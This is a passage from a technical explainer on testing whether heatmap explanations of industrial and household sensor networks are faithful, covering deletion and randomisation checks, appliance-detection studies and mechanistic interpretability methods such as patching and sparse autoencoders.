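Here W is the window that set off the alarm and K is 3. The method is a form of occlusion that uses more realistic replacement values. If the alarm went off while a tank was filling, the software should compare that window with earlier ones in which the tank filled normally. Distances between raw windows are unreliable with so many sensors, so the software first compresses each window to a few numbers. The researchers tried doing this with a second neural network, which produces eight numbers, and with a mapping technique called UMAP, which produces ten.

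On the SWaT data, the researchers measured the share of attacked devices that appeared among the three highest scores, averaged over 36 attacks. The version with the second neural network reached 53.7 percent and the UMAP version 48.1 percent, compared with 39.3 percent for ShaTS and 5.5 percent for ordinary SHAP. Both new versions beat ShaTS with all five types of alarm network tested.

Even so, in 14 of the 36 attacks the better version ranked none of the attacked devices in its top three. The result also depended on window length, falling from 59.2 percent with 5 readings to 28.7 percent with 500; the main test used 50. These percentages are not comparable with ShaTS's 14 out of 21, because that figure covers only detected attacks and comes from a network trained on labelled attacks, whereas Mishra and colleagues' networks trained only on normal operation.

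Each explanation took about 22 seconds. ShaTS took about as long in this test, which used longer windows and different equipment. That delay is acceptable for an engineer investigating an alarm, but too long for explaining every new window during an attack.

The method works best when the fault affects few sensors. If a burst pipe disturbs most of the plant, the other sensors are abnormal too, and even the closest normal windows may not be very similar. Also, when sensors are replaced one at a time, a second sensor that shows the same fault can keep the alarm score high.

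Mishra and colleagues also tried the method on a working blast furnace with Paul Wurth, a Luxembourg engineering company that employs one of them. The data contain 2 million observations from more than 100 sensors that measure temperature, pressure and gas composition. Furnace processes take hours, so finding the source of a problem early can save material and energy. The researchers compared the scores with past faults that experts had identified and with artificial faults, such as spikes, slow drifts and lost signals, that they added to chosen sensors.

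They report that process engineers found the right group of sensors highlighted in nearly all the cases they examined, but give no accuracy figures for the furnace. The artificial faults in single sensors were also a fairly easy test, because when one sensor drifts, the others still behave normally and the software can find good matches in the records. A real blockage in the furnace would probably disturb many sensors at once.

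## Testing whether the explanation is true of the network

The furnace engineers judged explanations by whether the highlighted sensors made sense to them. That can't establish whether the network used those sensors, because a network can reach a correct answer from the wrong readings, and a plausible heatmap would then hide the problem. Catching a bearing network that responds to a ventilation fan requires evidence that its heatmaps are faithful, meaning that they highlight what the network used.

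Researchers test an explanation indirectly, by changing the input or the network and seeing how the output or the heatmap responds, because a direct check would require tracing the computation, which nobody can do. They also measure stability, which is how little an explanation changes when they slightly disturb the input or retrain the network.

### Deleting and inserting the highlighted readings

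In a deletion test, the engineer ranks the readings by their scores, replaces the top few percent with neutral values and runs the network again:

deletion change at k% = |f(x) − f(x with the top k% replaced)|

If the network relied on those readings, its output should move a long way. An insertion test starts from an input made up entirely of neutral values and restores the real readings, highest scores first:

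insertion gap at k% = |f(x) − f(neutral input with the top k% of x restored)|

A heatmap does well if the deletion change is large and the insertion gap is small.

Some networks' output changes a lot whichever readings are deleted, so the engineer needs to compare the change with a control, such as deleting the same number of readings at random, in pieces of the same length. The heatmap passes if deleting its top readings changes the output clearly more than random deletion does. It fails if the two changes are about equal, even if the heatmap looks sensible.

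Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, used a stricter control, which is to delete the lowest-scored readings. They calculated

degradation score = average of [p(lowest-scored deleted) − p(highest-scored deleted)]

where p is the probability that the network still gives to its original answer, and the average covers each step of the deletion. The score runs from −1 to 1. Zero means that the order of deletion made no difference, and a negative score means that the readings marked as unimportant mattered more. On four public sets of sensor data, occlusion and Integrated Gradients were among the best methods. The plain gradient often scored around zero or below, so its ranking was frequently no better than a random one.

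### Disturbing the input slightly

For a noise test, the engineer adds small random errors to the readings, recomputes the heatmap and compares it with the original. One measure is the rank correlation between the two sets of scores. Another is the ratio

size of the change in the heatmap / size of the change in the input

which should be small. (It also depends on the scale of the heatmap, so an engineer who compares methods must first put their maps on the same scale.) An explanation fails if the scores rearrange themselves while the network's output hardly changes. An operator who sees two nearly identical alarms a minute apart, with different sensors highlighted, has good reason to ignore both explanations. If the output changes a lot as well, the network itself is unstable, and a faithful heatmap ought to change with it.

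The noise should be about as large as the sensor's real measurement error. Even then, passing the stability test proves little, because a program that coloured the last ten minutes of every window red would be perfectly stable without explaining anything about the network.

### Training the network again

Training starts from random weights, which the computer generates from a number called a seed. An engineer can train a second network on the same data with a different seed, then compare the two networks' heatmaps for the same inputs. The heatmaps pass this test if they agree closely.

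Low agreement is harder to interpret, because the attribution method may be unreliable or the two networks may be equally accurate but rely on different readings. In the second case, each heatmap could be right about its own network. Deletion tests can help distinguish the two cases. If deleting the readings each heatmap highlights changes its own network's output much more than the other's, the networks probably do rely on different readings.

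Whatever causes the disagreement, a supplier that retrains its network every year could give a customer a different explanation for the same answer about the same meter readings. An engineer should also hesitate to draw conclusions about a machine from a heatmap that depends on a random seed.

### Replacing the learned weights with random ones

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a check that changes the network and keeps the input the same. The engineer produces a heatmap to explain an answer, replaces the trained weights with random numbers, and produces a second heatmap for the same input. The randomised network has lost everything it learned, so the heatmap should change drastically. If the two heatmaps look alike, the explanation method fails the check, because its heatmaps can't depend much on what the network learned.

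"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomised an image network in 17 stages, from the output back towards the input. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed as the network was randomised. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values as it passes back through the network, produced the same picture at every stage. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without a trained model.

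Integrated Gradients had a mixed result. In its map for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline stayed visible after several stages of randomisation. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high when the researchers ignored whether each score was positive or negative, but when they included the sign, it fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers.

The reason is that Integrated Gradients and some forms of LRP roughly multiply each input value by a gradient. Where the input is large, the product tends to be large whatever the gradient is. Meter data have the same property. Suppose two untrained networks have random gradients of (0.3, −0.5, 0.4, −0.2, 0.1) and (0.4, −0.1, 0.3, 0.5, −0.2) for five readings in which a kettle comes on and goes off:

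| Meter reading | 200 W | 200 W | 2,200 W | 2,200 W | 200 W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, network A | 60 | −100 | 880 | −440 | 20 |
| Scores, network B | 80 | −20 | 660 | 1,100 | −40 |

Both heatmaps are strongest where the kettle ran, although neither network has learned anything about kettles. The rank correlation between the heatmaps is 0.6 if the engineer ignores the signs of their values and −0.1 otherwise. A supplier whose heatmaps show only the size of each value could show a customer what looks like convincing evidence of kettle detection from a network that cannot detect kettles.

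Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on data with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95 percent of their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. When applied to these networks, Integrated Gradients still produced maps that traced the shapes of handwritten digits, and an analyst could have mistaken those maps for genuine explanations.

Failing the randomised-weights check is not always conclusive, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the task. If each picture contains only one object, any map that follows the picture's shapes will highlight it. The researchers therefore made pictures with two objects and trained a separate network to identify each. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the check. Its maps highlighted the object that determined the label, and they changed when the network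 changed.

An engineer could run a similar check on meter data by adding a recorded kettle run and a recorded toaster run to the same window, then training one network to detect kettles and another to detect toasters. A useful explanation method should produce clearly different heatmaps for the two networks. If both heatmaps highlight every large rise in power, they depend more on the meter record than on the network.

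### When the altered input resembles nothing in training

Deletion tests have a weakness of their own, which a longer version of the earlier kettle detector can show. This one applies the same 1,500-watt rule to the largest jump anywhere in a window. Given the readings

200, 200, 200, 2,200, 2,200, 2,200, 200

it outputs 500, because of the jump between the third and fourth readings. A correct heatmap would mark those two.

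Now suppose the engineer deletes these two readings by replacing both with 200 watts. The jump moves one place to the right, between the fourth and fifth readings, and the output is still 500. If the engineer replaces them with zero, the jump becomes 2,200 watts and the output rises to 700. The correct heatmap fails both times. A heatmap that marks the whole boil does much better, because replacing all three high readings with 200 watts brings the output down to zero, even though the detector does not measure how long the power stays high.

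Insertion gives the right result for the correct heatmap. The engineer starts with every reading at 200 watts, restores the third and fourth, and gets the full output of 500. This is a good reason to run both tests, and to look at a few of the altered inputs instead of relying on the averages.

A neural network's output may mean very little for a window unlike those it was trained on, such as a wash with two minutes cut out of the heating phase. If deleting the highlighted readings changes the output a lot, those readings may have been important, or the window may only have become strange. Deleting random readings is a partial control because it also produces strange windows. The random pieces should be the same length as the highlighted ones, because scattered replacements create many more sudden steps than one solid block.

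Engineers can also try several replacement values and check whether the ranking of methods stays the same. Baer and colleagues mention another remedy from earlier research: including altered inputs in the network's training data, so that they are not entirely new to it. But this produces a different network from the one the supplier sells, and an explanation that is faithful to one need not be faithful to the other.

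### Answers that deletion cannot disturb

Replacement values can also favour one of the network's possible answers. Suppose a kettle detector is 98 percent sure that a kettle ran, and replacing the highlighted readings with ordinary background power reduces this to 5 percent, a deletion change of 0.93. In a window without a kettle, the same replacement barely changes the detector's output, because background power is evidence that no kettle ran. The deletion change for that window is about zero, even if its heatmap is equally faithful.

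The average then depends on what share of the windows contain a kettle. It would be about 0.84 if 90 percent did, and about 0.09 if 10 percent did. A supplier could raise its published score a great deal by choosing days with more kettle use.

Baer and colleagues found this kind of imbalance in real data, including recordings of engine noise and of household electrical devices. They tested five attribution methods on two types of network, with several replacement values. On one engine dataset, the outputs for one class hardly responded to any replacement, while those for the other class often changed a lot. The replacements with the best average scores tended to have the largest differences between classes.

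They suggest subtracting a penalty from the average score. For two classes with mean degradation scores D₀ and D₁, the full penalty gives

adjusted score = average score − ½|D₁ − D₀|.

If the classes are the same size, the adjusted score is the score of the worse class. For example, scores of 1 and 0 average 0.5, and the penalty reduces that to 0. With the other engine dataset and zero as the replacement value, no method had an adjusted score above 0.005 on either network. The test was therefore almost uninformative for one of the two classes. Adjusted scores were higher for the electrical devices, but these fall into seven classes, and averaging the differences over every pair of classes may hide a large difference between two of them.

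Publishing a separate score for each class would be simpler. An alarm network would have one score for explanations of alarms and another for explanations of silence. Replacing readings with normal values can test why an alarm went off, but it can hardly test why the network missed a fault, since the output was already "normal". To test that, an engineer could insert readings from a fault that the network does detect and see which of them set off the alarm.

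### A framework for appliance heatmaps

Batic and colleagues applied measurements of this kind to NILM, where researchers had previously judged heatmaps by eye. They trained sequence-to-point networks on UK-DALE and REFIT and tested each on one unseen house. For each of four appliances, they randomly picked 30 days on which the appliance ran and used five methods to explain the network's estimates.

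Their deletion test cuts a window into segments of 40 seconds for washing machines and dishwashers and 24 seconds for kettles and microwaves. The software replaces the segments with the 250 watts of background load mentioned earlier, starting with the most important, until it has altered about 37 percent of the window. After each replacement, it measures how much the error in watts and the F1 score have worsened. The faithfulness score is the area under the resulting curve, so a heatmap scores well if the first few replacements cause most of the worsening.

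The background load is a better choice than zero because it keeps each reading at a believable level, but it doesn't make the whole window believable. Forty seconds at 250 watts in the middle of a heating phase looks as if the heater had switched off and on again.

A more serious limitation is that the test compares the estimates with the submeter, not with the network's original estimate. If the network wrongly reports a washing machine and the heatmap correctly marks the readings responsible, replacing them makes the estimate more accurate, which lowers the heatmap's score. This matters little when the network is accurate, but explanations are most useful when the network makes mistakes.

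Batic and colleagues also measured how stable each heatmap was under noise, averaging over 35 repetitions, and how concentrated it was. Concentration matters because a heatmap that marks everything as important could be faithful but wouldn't help a reader. LRP did best overall on the three measures, although Integrated Gradients had strong results on some REFIT appliances. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the input, was reliable in most cases.

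Grad-CAM was much less faithful than the other methods for dishwashers. In one plotted example, it highlighted part of the signal where the dishwasher was not very active. It also did poorly on washing machines in REFIT. A later version, Grad-CAM++, was more faithful and stable, but its maps were more spread out. Earlier work on power-quality faults had recommended Grad-CAM as the best method. Grad-CAM had also passed Adebayo and colleagues' randomised-weights check, which shows only that a heatmap depends on the trained weights and not that it marks the right readings.

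The good result for LRP may not carry over to other networks. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), a benchmark of explanation methods, found that LRP had low faithfulness and robustness. It attributes this to LRP's tendency to mark very few inputs, so that it misses others that matter and small changes can alter which ones it marks. The results also depend on LRP's settings, which Batic and colleagues had adjusted to each dataset. A supplier should therefore test its chosen method on its own network. Batic and colleagues later used the same three measures in *XNILMBoost* (2024) to assess networks trained using explanations.

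### A test on simulated aircraft engines

In *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used deletion, insertion, noise and retraining to test explanations of networks that estimate the remaining useful life of simulated C-MAPSS engines. Each network read the last 30 cycles of an engine's sensor record. Each cell in the heatmap corresponds to one sensor's value in one cycle.

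They used Integrated Gradients and occlusion to explain a recurrent network, which reads the cycles in order. They also used a transformer, a type of network that calculates how much weight to give each cycle. Engineers often present these weights, called attention, as an explanation because they are available without further calculation. The two networks were similarly accurate, with typical errors of about 16 cycles.

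| Result on 40 test engines | Integrated Gradients | Occlusion | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in predicted life after deleting the top 20% of cells | 35.8 cycles | 35.3 cycles | 12.6 cycles |
| Gap from the original prediction with only the top 20% restored | 11.7 cycles | 10.7 cycles | 39.1 cycles |
| Rank correlation after adding noise | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.982 |
| Rank correlation between two training seeds | 0.634 | 0.559 | Not measured |

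All three methods look equally trustworthy in the noise test, but attention looks far worse in the deletion and insertion tests. Someone who saw only the noise test's correlation of 0.98 could therefore have chosen attention. That correlation is easy to reach because the noise was very small, at 5 percent of each sensor's normal spread. Nguyen and colleagues chose that level by convention, not from a sensor's specification.

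The comparison with attention is not quite fair, though, because the attention scores came from a different network, which may react less to missing data. They are also the same for every sensor in a given cycle, so deleting the top 20 percent removes six whole cycles and leaves the other 24 intact. Deletion based on the other methods' scores can remove the most informative sensors throughout the window. Even so, an engineer cannot use these attention weights to decide which sensor to inspect.

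The researchers did not delete cells at random for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the 36-cycle change would have followed from deleting any 20 percent. The change is more than twice the network's typical error. The test may also favour the two better methods, because it replaced deleted cells with zero, which was the average over the training engines after the software rescaled the sensor values. Occlusion substitutes the same value to calculate its scores, and Integrated Gradients uses it as the reference input. In two harder parts of the data, each with six operating conditions and 20 test engines, occlusion did better than Integrated Gradients, with changes of 61 cycles against 42 and 52 against 35.

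Agreement between training seeds was only moderate, and even that may be inflated. In the kettle example above, two networks with random gradients reached 0.6 when the signs were ignored. If Nguyen and colleagues ignored the signs here, as they did in the noise test, part of the agreement may come from the sensor readings themselves, since a sensor far from its average tends to get a large score from any network. They cite the randomised-weights check, which would have helped to settle this, but did not run it.

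Even so, their advice to maintenance engineers is sound. They recommend reporting the network's accuracy, a deletion curve and the agreement between seeds. If deleting 20 percent of the cells barely changes the prediction, they do not consider the heatmap a diagnosis. The random-deletion curve should go on the same chart.

### Comparing heatmaps with submeters

A submeter seems to offer a more direct test, because it records when the appliance ran. CamAL, the dishwasher detector described earlier, uses heatmaps to estimate when the dishwasher ran. Petralia and colleagues at the French electricity supplier EDF and several research institutions designed it to avoid the cost of training on submeter data. They put that cost at about $1,000 per home for sensors and $1,500 a year for maintenance, compared with $10 for a questionnaire.

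CamAL therefore trains on one label for a whole window, which records only whether the appliance ran. It can also train on whether the household owns the appliance. It then finds the times of use as follows:

1. If CamAL does not detect the appliance, it marks it as off throughout the window.
2. Otherwise, the software takes the class activation map from each of the five networks and divides it by its own highest value, so that no network dominates.
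3. It averages the five maps.
4. It multiplies the average map by the meter reading at each moment.
5. It puts the result through a sigmoid, a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and marks the appliance as on wherever the value is at least 0.5.

The tiny network in the last section had a class activation map of (−0.5, 5.5, −0.5, −0.5). Dividing by 5.5 gives about (−0.09, 1, −0.09, −0.09). Multiplying these values by meter readings of 0.2, 2.2, 0.2 and 0.2 kilowatts gives about −0.02, 2.2, −0.02 and −0.02. The sigmoid is then 0.90 at the second moment and just under 0.50 at the other three, so the appliance counts as on only at the second moment.

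The published formula must be incomplete. A sigmoid is at least 0.5 whenever its input is zero or more, and a house's meter reading is not normally negative, so multiplying by the reading can't change which moments count as on. Yet Petralia and colleagues report that removing the multiplication and sigmoid lowered the average F1 in REFIT from 0.336 to 0.165, mostly because of false activations. The software may do something that the formula omits, such as subtracting the average reading first. A buyer should ask what the software does here, because this step accounts for about half of the score.

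The table shows how well CamAL, trained with one label per window, detected when each appliance was on in houses outside its training data. F1 here measures how closely its on and off times match the submeter's, moment by moment.

| Appliance | REFIT | UK-DALE | IDEAL | EDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shower | – | – | 0.89 | – |
| Kettle | 0.70 | 0.76 | – | – |
| Electric car | – | – | – | 0.74 |
| Dishwasher | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.32 | – |
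| Microwave | 0.16 | 0.13 | – | – |
| Washing machine | 0.14 | – | 0.04 | – |

Petralia and colleagues give the average over the 11 cases as 0.38, although the scores they list average 0.44. The spread of the scores matters more than either average. A household could probably use CamAL to find out when someone showered, but its times for washing machines are almost useless. An electric shower draws about 8 kilowatts and little else in a British home resembles it, while a washing machine runs for a long time at changing power levels.

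Networks trained on all the submeter data did better than CamAL in all 11 cases, though CamAL came close in 5. These networks needed on average 144 times as many labels as CamAL to match its performance. In IDEAL, a dataset of 255 British homes, CamAL did better when trained on questionnaires about which appliances people owned than when trained on data from the 39 homes with submeters. Those 39 homes were also the test set, and the description does not rule out that their questionnaires were in the training data.

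*DeviceScope* (Petralia, Boniol and colleagues, 2025) describes a web application that lets people explore such results. A user picks a house and a window of six hours, twelve hours or a day, guesses from the meter record which appliances ran, and then compares the guess with CamAL's answer and the submeter reading. This is a good way to learn where the system fails, but customers' homes usually have no submeter to compare with, and the on-screen bars look the same whether they are right or wrong.

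### Does better detection bring better timing?

A supplier without submeters might hope that a network that detects an appliance well also locates it well. Petralia and colleagues compared the two abilities across their 11 cases. They measured detection by balanced accuracy, the average of the network's accuracy on windows with the appliance and its accuracy on windows without it. Where balanced accuracy exceeded 90 percent, localisation F1 was above 0.7.

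Below that level, detection was a poor guide to localisation. CamAL located electric cars fairly well, but it located other appliances with similar detection scores poorly. Petralia and colleagues still suggest using detection as a stand-in for localisation when no submeter data are available. 11 points from very different appliances seem too little evidence for that. Showers and kettles may be easy both to detect and to locate, which would produce the pattern even if making a detector better at detection did not make it better at localisation.

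Another of their experiments supports this doubt. On the REFIT data, they varied the number of networks in CamAL from 1 to 15. Detection stayed about the same, while localisation was worst with one network, best with four or five, and declined beyond that. Versions of CamAL with similar detection scores can therefore differ considerably in how well they localise in time.

This could happen because a network needs only one reliable sign to detect a washing machine, such as the ramps in power during the final spin, but must mark every moment the machine was on to locate the wash. A network that detects the machine from the spin alone does not need the first hour of data, so a faithful heatmap would leave that hour unmarked.

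### Where the appliance ran and which readings the network used

That heatmap would match the submeter poorly but do well in a deletion test. The results would differ because the submeter can show when the machine ran, while the deletion test is meant to show which readings the network used.

The untrained networks in the kettle example show the opposite case. Their heatmaps were strongest when the kettle ran, so they would agree well with a submeter, but they reflected the size of the readings rather than anything the networks had learned. A supplier who advertises heatmaps that match submeter data has therefore not shown that the heatmaps explain the network.

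When a network makes a mistake, an explanation that is true of the network will not match what the appliance actually did. Batic and colleagues describe a dishwasher in UK-DALE that their network misclassified as a washing machine. LRP gave high scores to earlier spikes in power that resembled parts of a wash, which suggests that the network had learned to associate washing machines with several cycles. A submeter on the washing machine would have read zero, so checking the explanation against it would count every highlighted reading as an error. But a developer would want to see those readings to correct the network, perhaps by training it to tell the two machines apart.

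*Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of test on artificial data. Each series had 150 readings of random noise, with a pattern such as a pulse or a wave added at a random place. The networks had to tell a weak pattern from a strong one, or a short one from a long one. Because the researchers had placed the patterns, they could measure how accurately each heatmap marked them, just as submeter readings make it possible to check a heatmap for an appliance. They also calculated degradation scores by deletion.

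The heatmaps located the stronger or longer pattern better in seven of the eight datasets, but in six of the eight they scored better on deletion for the weaker or shorter pattern. For individual series, the rank correlation between location and deletion scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, so a good score on one measure said almost nothing about the score on the other. In one case, Integrated Gradients had location scores of 0.14 for short waves and 0.17 for long ones, where 1 is perfect, but deletion scores of 0.74 for the short waves and about zero for the long ones.

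This doesn't establish which measure was wrong. A network may recognise a raised stretch of signal by its edges alone, and a heatmap that marks only the edges would then be faithful but get a low location score. Deletion also has a problem, because every training series contained a pattern. A series with its pattern deleted therefore belongs to neither class, and the network's output for it may be arbitrary. The data were also much simpler than a household's meter record.

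The right test depends on what the heatmap is for. If a supplier wants to tell customers when their dishwasher ran, it should compare the times the heatmap highlights with submeter readings from homes it did not train on. For this use, it hardly matters whether the heatmap is faithful to the network's working. If a factory wants to know whether its bearing network has learned the wrong thing, it has no equivalent of a submeter reading to compare with, but engineers can create a case where they know the answer. They could add the sound of a fan to every faulty recording in a copy of the training data, train a network on that copy, and confirm that removing the fan changes its diagnoses. If the heatmaps for that network do not show the fan, the factory should not count on them to reveal a similar mistake in the network it plans to use.

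## Looking inside the network

If a bearing network has learned to respond to a fan, some of its internal values must change when the fan is on. Attribution relates the input readings to the output and skips the layers in between, so a heatmap may mark the fan's frequency without showing which part of the network responds to it. Mechanistic interpretability studies those parts. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) describes its goal as finding the components that cause a behaviour. A researcher can establish that a component does so only by changing it and checking whether the output changes.

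### Reading information out of a layer

The numbers that a layer produces for one input are its activations. In CamAL, for example, they are the feature maps. A probe is a small model that tries to recover some known fact from them. To probe for the fan, an engineer would run the network on recordings made with and without it, save the activations h of one layer, and fit

probability that the fan was on = σ(w · h + c)

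where w is a list of weights, c is a constant and σ is the sigmoid function that CamAL also uses. The network itself stays as it was. If the probe works on recordings of other bearings, the layer carries information about the fan.

*On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models* (2025) fitted simple probes to Chronos and MOMENT, two large general-purpose time-series networks. The probes recovered the slope of a trend and the size of a sudden shift in level fairly well, but did worse on frequencies and on stretched or compressed time. The networks may store these in a form that a simple probe cannot recover, so a failed probe is weak evidence that the information is missing.

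A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information it detects. For example, a kettle detector's layers probably encode the house's total power whether or not the network's output depends on it.

### Switching parts off and swapping them

Ablation tests whether the network uses a particular part to produce its output. The engineer replaces the part's activation with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and runs the rest of the network as usual. In activation patching, the replacement is the same part's activation from a different input. For example, the engineer might copy one feature map from a window with a kettle into a window without one, and see whether the network now detects a kettle.

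The two methods can disagree, even in a network small enough to follow by eye. Suppose a detector takes two meter readings, a and b, and has three internal units. Units 1 and 2 both calculate max(0, b − a − 1,500), and unit 3 holds b. The output is the larger of units 1 and 2. When a kettle switches on and the readings go from 200 to 2,200 watts, the output is 500. When both readings are 200 watts, the output is 0.

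| Unit | Output for the kettle window with this unit set to zero | Output for the quiet window with this unit copied from the kettle window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (jump) | 500 | 500 |
| 2 (jump, duplicate) | 500 | 500 |
| 3 (level) | 500 | 0 |

Ablation suggests that no unit matters, just as occlusion can miss sensors that duplicate each other, but patching finds both jump units. If the output were the smaller of units 1 and 2, ablation would find both, while patching one unit at a time would find neither. A probe would recover the level perfectly from unit 3, although the output never uses it.

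Backups like this occur in real networks. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for them in a small language model by removing the parts known to do a task and measuring which of the remaining parts became more important. This method identified the known backups with an AUROC of 94.1 percent, compared with 66.5 percent for the best method that examined only the intact network.

Cirillo and colleagues demonstrate patching on a network that classifies sounds from pictures of their frequencies. They ran the network on a recording of rain, but replaced the output of one module in the first block with that module's output for a recording of a vacuum cleaner. The network's score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753 and its answer changed. Patching the corresponding module in the second or third block also changed the answer, but patching it in later blocks did not. The example uses a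 single pair of recordings.

Each part needs its own run, which takes a long time in a large network. A shortcut called attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient:

estimated change = gradient of the output with respect to h × (replacement h − original h)

summed over the numbers in h. Like any estimate from a single gradient, it can be wrong when the replacement is a large change.

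Researchers can also push a network's activations in a chosen direction. *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models* (2024) did this to MOMENT and Chronos, and turned flat outputs into rising, falling or oscillating ones. The activations had to be changed at every position in the series to get the intended result. This shows that a direction can influence the output, but the network might seldom use that direction on ordinary data.

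### A small classifier traced by patching

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-based Time Series Classification*, Kalnāre, Kitharidis and colleagues (2025) patched a network that identifies which of nine men is pronouncing a Japanese vowel.

Each recording covers 12 channels at 25 moments. The network is a transformer with three layers. Each layer has eight attention heads, which are parallel units that combine information from different moments. The network trained on 270 recordings and classified 97.57 percent of 370 others correctly, making nine errors.

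The researchers took a recording that the network had misclassified, giving the right speaker a probability of 10.7 percent. They copied in activations from another recording of the same speaker, which the network had classified with near certainty. They repeated the experiment with a second speaker. The table shows the change in the right speaker's probability, in percentage points. Heads are numbered from 0.

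| Part replaced | First speaker (10.7% before) | Second speaker (18.5% before) |
|---|---|---|
| All heads in the first layer | +89 | +67 |
| All heads in the second layer | +87 | +41 |
| All heads in the third layer | +82 | +55 |
| First layer, head 0 | +44 | −8 |
| First layer, head 3 | +26 | +19 |
| First layer, head 6 | +68 | +15 |

For the first speaker, head 6 alone was enough to correct the mistake. Kalnāre and colleagues write that four other heads also raised the probability above 78 percent, but their heatmap shows only head 6 doing so. No head in the second or third layer added more than 18 points.

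The researchers conclude that a few early heads account for most of the effect of patching. The second speaker's results are a reason for caution, because head 3 had the largest effect there, that effect was much smaller, and patching head 0 lowered the probability. The effects of separate patches also cannot simply be added together. For the first speaker, patching the eight first-layer heads one at a time produced gains totaling 340 percentage points, although the probability could rise by only 89. When the researchers combined patches of single moments within heads, five patches brought the probability to 54 percent, a sixth lowered it to 48, and ten brought it to 74.

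The experiment therefore identifies parts that can correct two mistakes. It does not explain how the network tells nine speakers apart, and the researchers say they do not provide a full reconstruction. Cirillo and colleagues describe the same difficulty more generally, noting that a part that causes a behaviour on some inputs may have almost no effect on others.

### Separating mixed signals

A single unit often responds to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, meaning separate numbers to store them in. Suppose a layer has only two numbers and represents three appliances as directions 120 degrees apart:

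kettle (1, 0), shower (−0.5, 0.87), fridge (−0.5, −0.87)

All three appliances affect the first number, so nobody could interpret that number by itself. The layer can still distinguish the appliances as long as they rarely run at the same time.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate features. It is a second network, which takes an activation x from the first and rewrites it as a longer list z, most of it zeros:

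z = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

Here x̂ is the reconstruction of x, and W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are weights that the computer sets by minimising

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|.

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises activity in z, and a larger λ leaves fewer units active. A common variant, TopK, drops the second term and keeps only the k largest values in z.

In the example, the rows of W₁ and the columns of W₂ could be the three appliance directions, with b₁ and b₂ at zero. A kettle of strength 2 gives x = (2, 0). The dot products of x with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1, so z = (2, 0, 0), and the reconstruction is exactly (2, 0). If a shower of strength 2 runs as well, x becomes about (1, 1.73) and z becomes (1, 1, 0). The autoencoder identifies both appliances but reconstructs each at half its strength. Such errors matter later, when researchers put the reconstruction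 back into the network.

A buyer may also see the term "sparse autoencoder" used with another meaning. In *Intelligent Condition Based Monitoring Techniques for Bearing Fault Diagnosis* (2019), the sparse autoencoder is part of the network that diagnoses faults, not a tool for inspecting a network.

### The Chronos study

In *Dissecting Chronos*, Anurag Mishra (March 2026) applied sparse autoencoders to Chronos-T5-Large, a forecasting network with 710 million weights. The network has an encoder, which processes past readings, and a decoder, which produces the forecast. Mishra trained six autoencoders, three on the encoder and three on the decoder. Each rewrites 1,024 numbers as 8,192 features, of which at most 64 are active at a time.

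Mishra labeled the features by running the network on artificial series with known properties, such as a trend or a sudden shift, and checking which features rose and fell with each property. Of the 49,152 features, 82.8 percent matched no property well enough to get a label. The share of features with a label was highest in the last encoder layer, at 59.8 percent, and below 6 percent throughout the decoder.

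Mishra then switched off features one at a time, in 392 ablations across three encoder layers. The test data were records from transformers in electricity substations. Mishra measured error with the continuous ranked probability score, which suits forecasts that give a range of possible values and is lower for better forecasts. The effect shown in the table is the rise in this score.

| Encoder layer | Features tested | Median effect | Mean effect | Largest effect |
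|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 64 | 0.95 | 3.05 | 26.32 |
| Middle | 64 | 1.26 | 5.15 | 38.61 |
| Final | 64 | 2.98 | 3.73 | 11.65 |
| Final, larger run | 200 | 2.37 | 2.37 | 2.44 |

All 392 ablations made the forecasts worse. Mishra concludes that the network uses every tested feature and cannot recover a removed feature's information from the others.

### Does every feature matter?

The larger run on the final layer makes this doubtful. Its 200 effects were almost identical, with a standard deviation of 0.03. When Mishra removed the features cumulatively, the error was 3.59 with one feature gone and 3.58 with 200 gone. It is hard to see how each feature could have an effect of 2.37 on its own if removing another 199 does not increase the error.

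The definition of the effect offers an explanation. To switch off a feature, Mishra replaces the network's real activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction minus that feature, then compares the error with that of the original network. The measured effect therefore has two parts:

effect of feature j = (E_rec − E_orig) + (E_without j − E_rec)

E_orig is the error of the untouched network, E_rec is the error with the full reconstruction in place, and E_without j is the error when feature j is removed from that reconstruction. Only the second bracket measures the effect of removing the feature. The first is the error added by using an imperfect reconstruction, which is the same for every feature in the layer.

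Mishra does not report E_rec, so the size of the first bracket can only be inferred. If that bracket accounts for nearly all of the 2.37, the original error was about 1.2 and the reconstruction alone raised it to about 3.6. This would explain both the near-identical effects and the flat removal curve. It would also mean that a feature that was never active would pass the test, with an effect of about 2.37.

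This objection does not explain the results for the middle layer. Reconstruction there probably has an effect of no more than about 1.26, the median effect, so it cannot account for an effect of 38.61. Removing 64 features together also raised the error from 2.61 to 25.32. Some features in that layer probably matter, although it is odd that removing one of them did more damage than removing all 64, if both tests used the same 64 features. The runs on 64 features used only 256 windows, with four sample forecasts for each, and Mishra calls them statistically limited.

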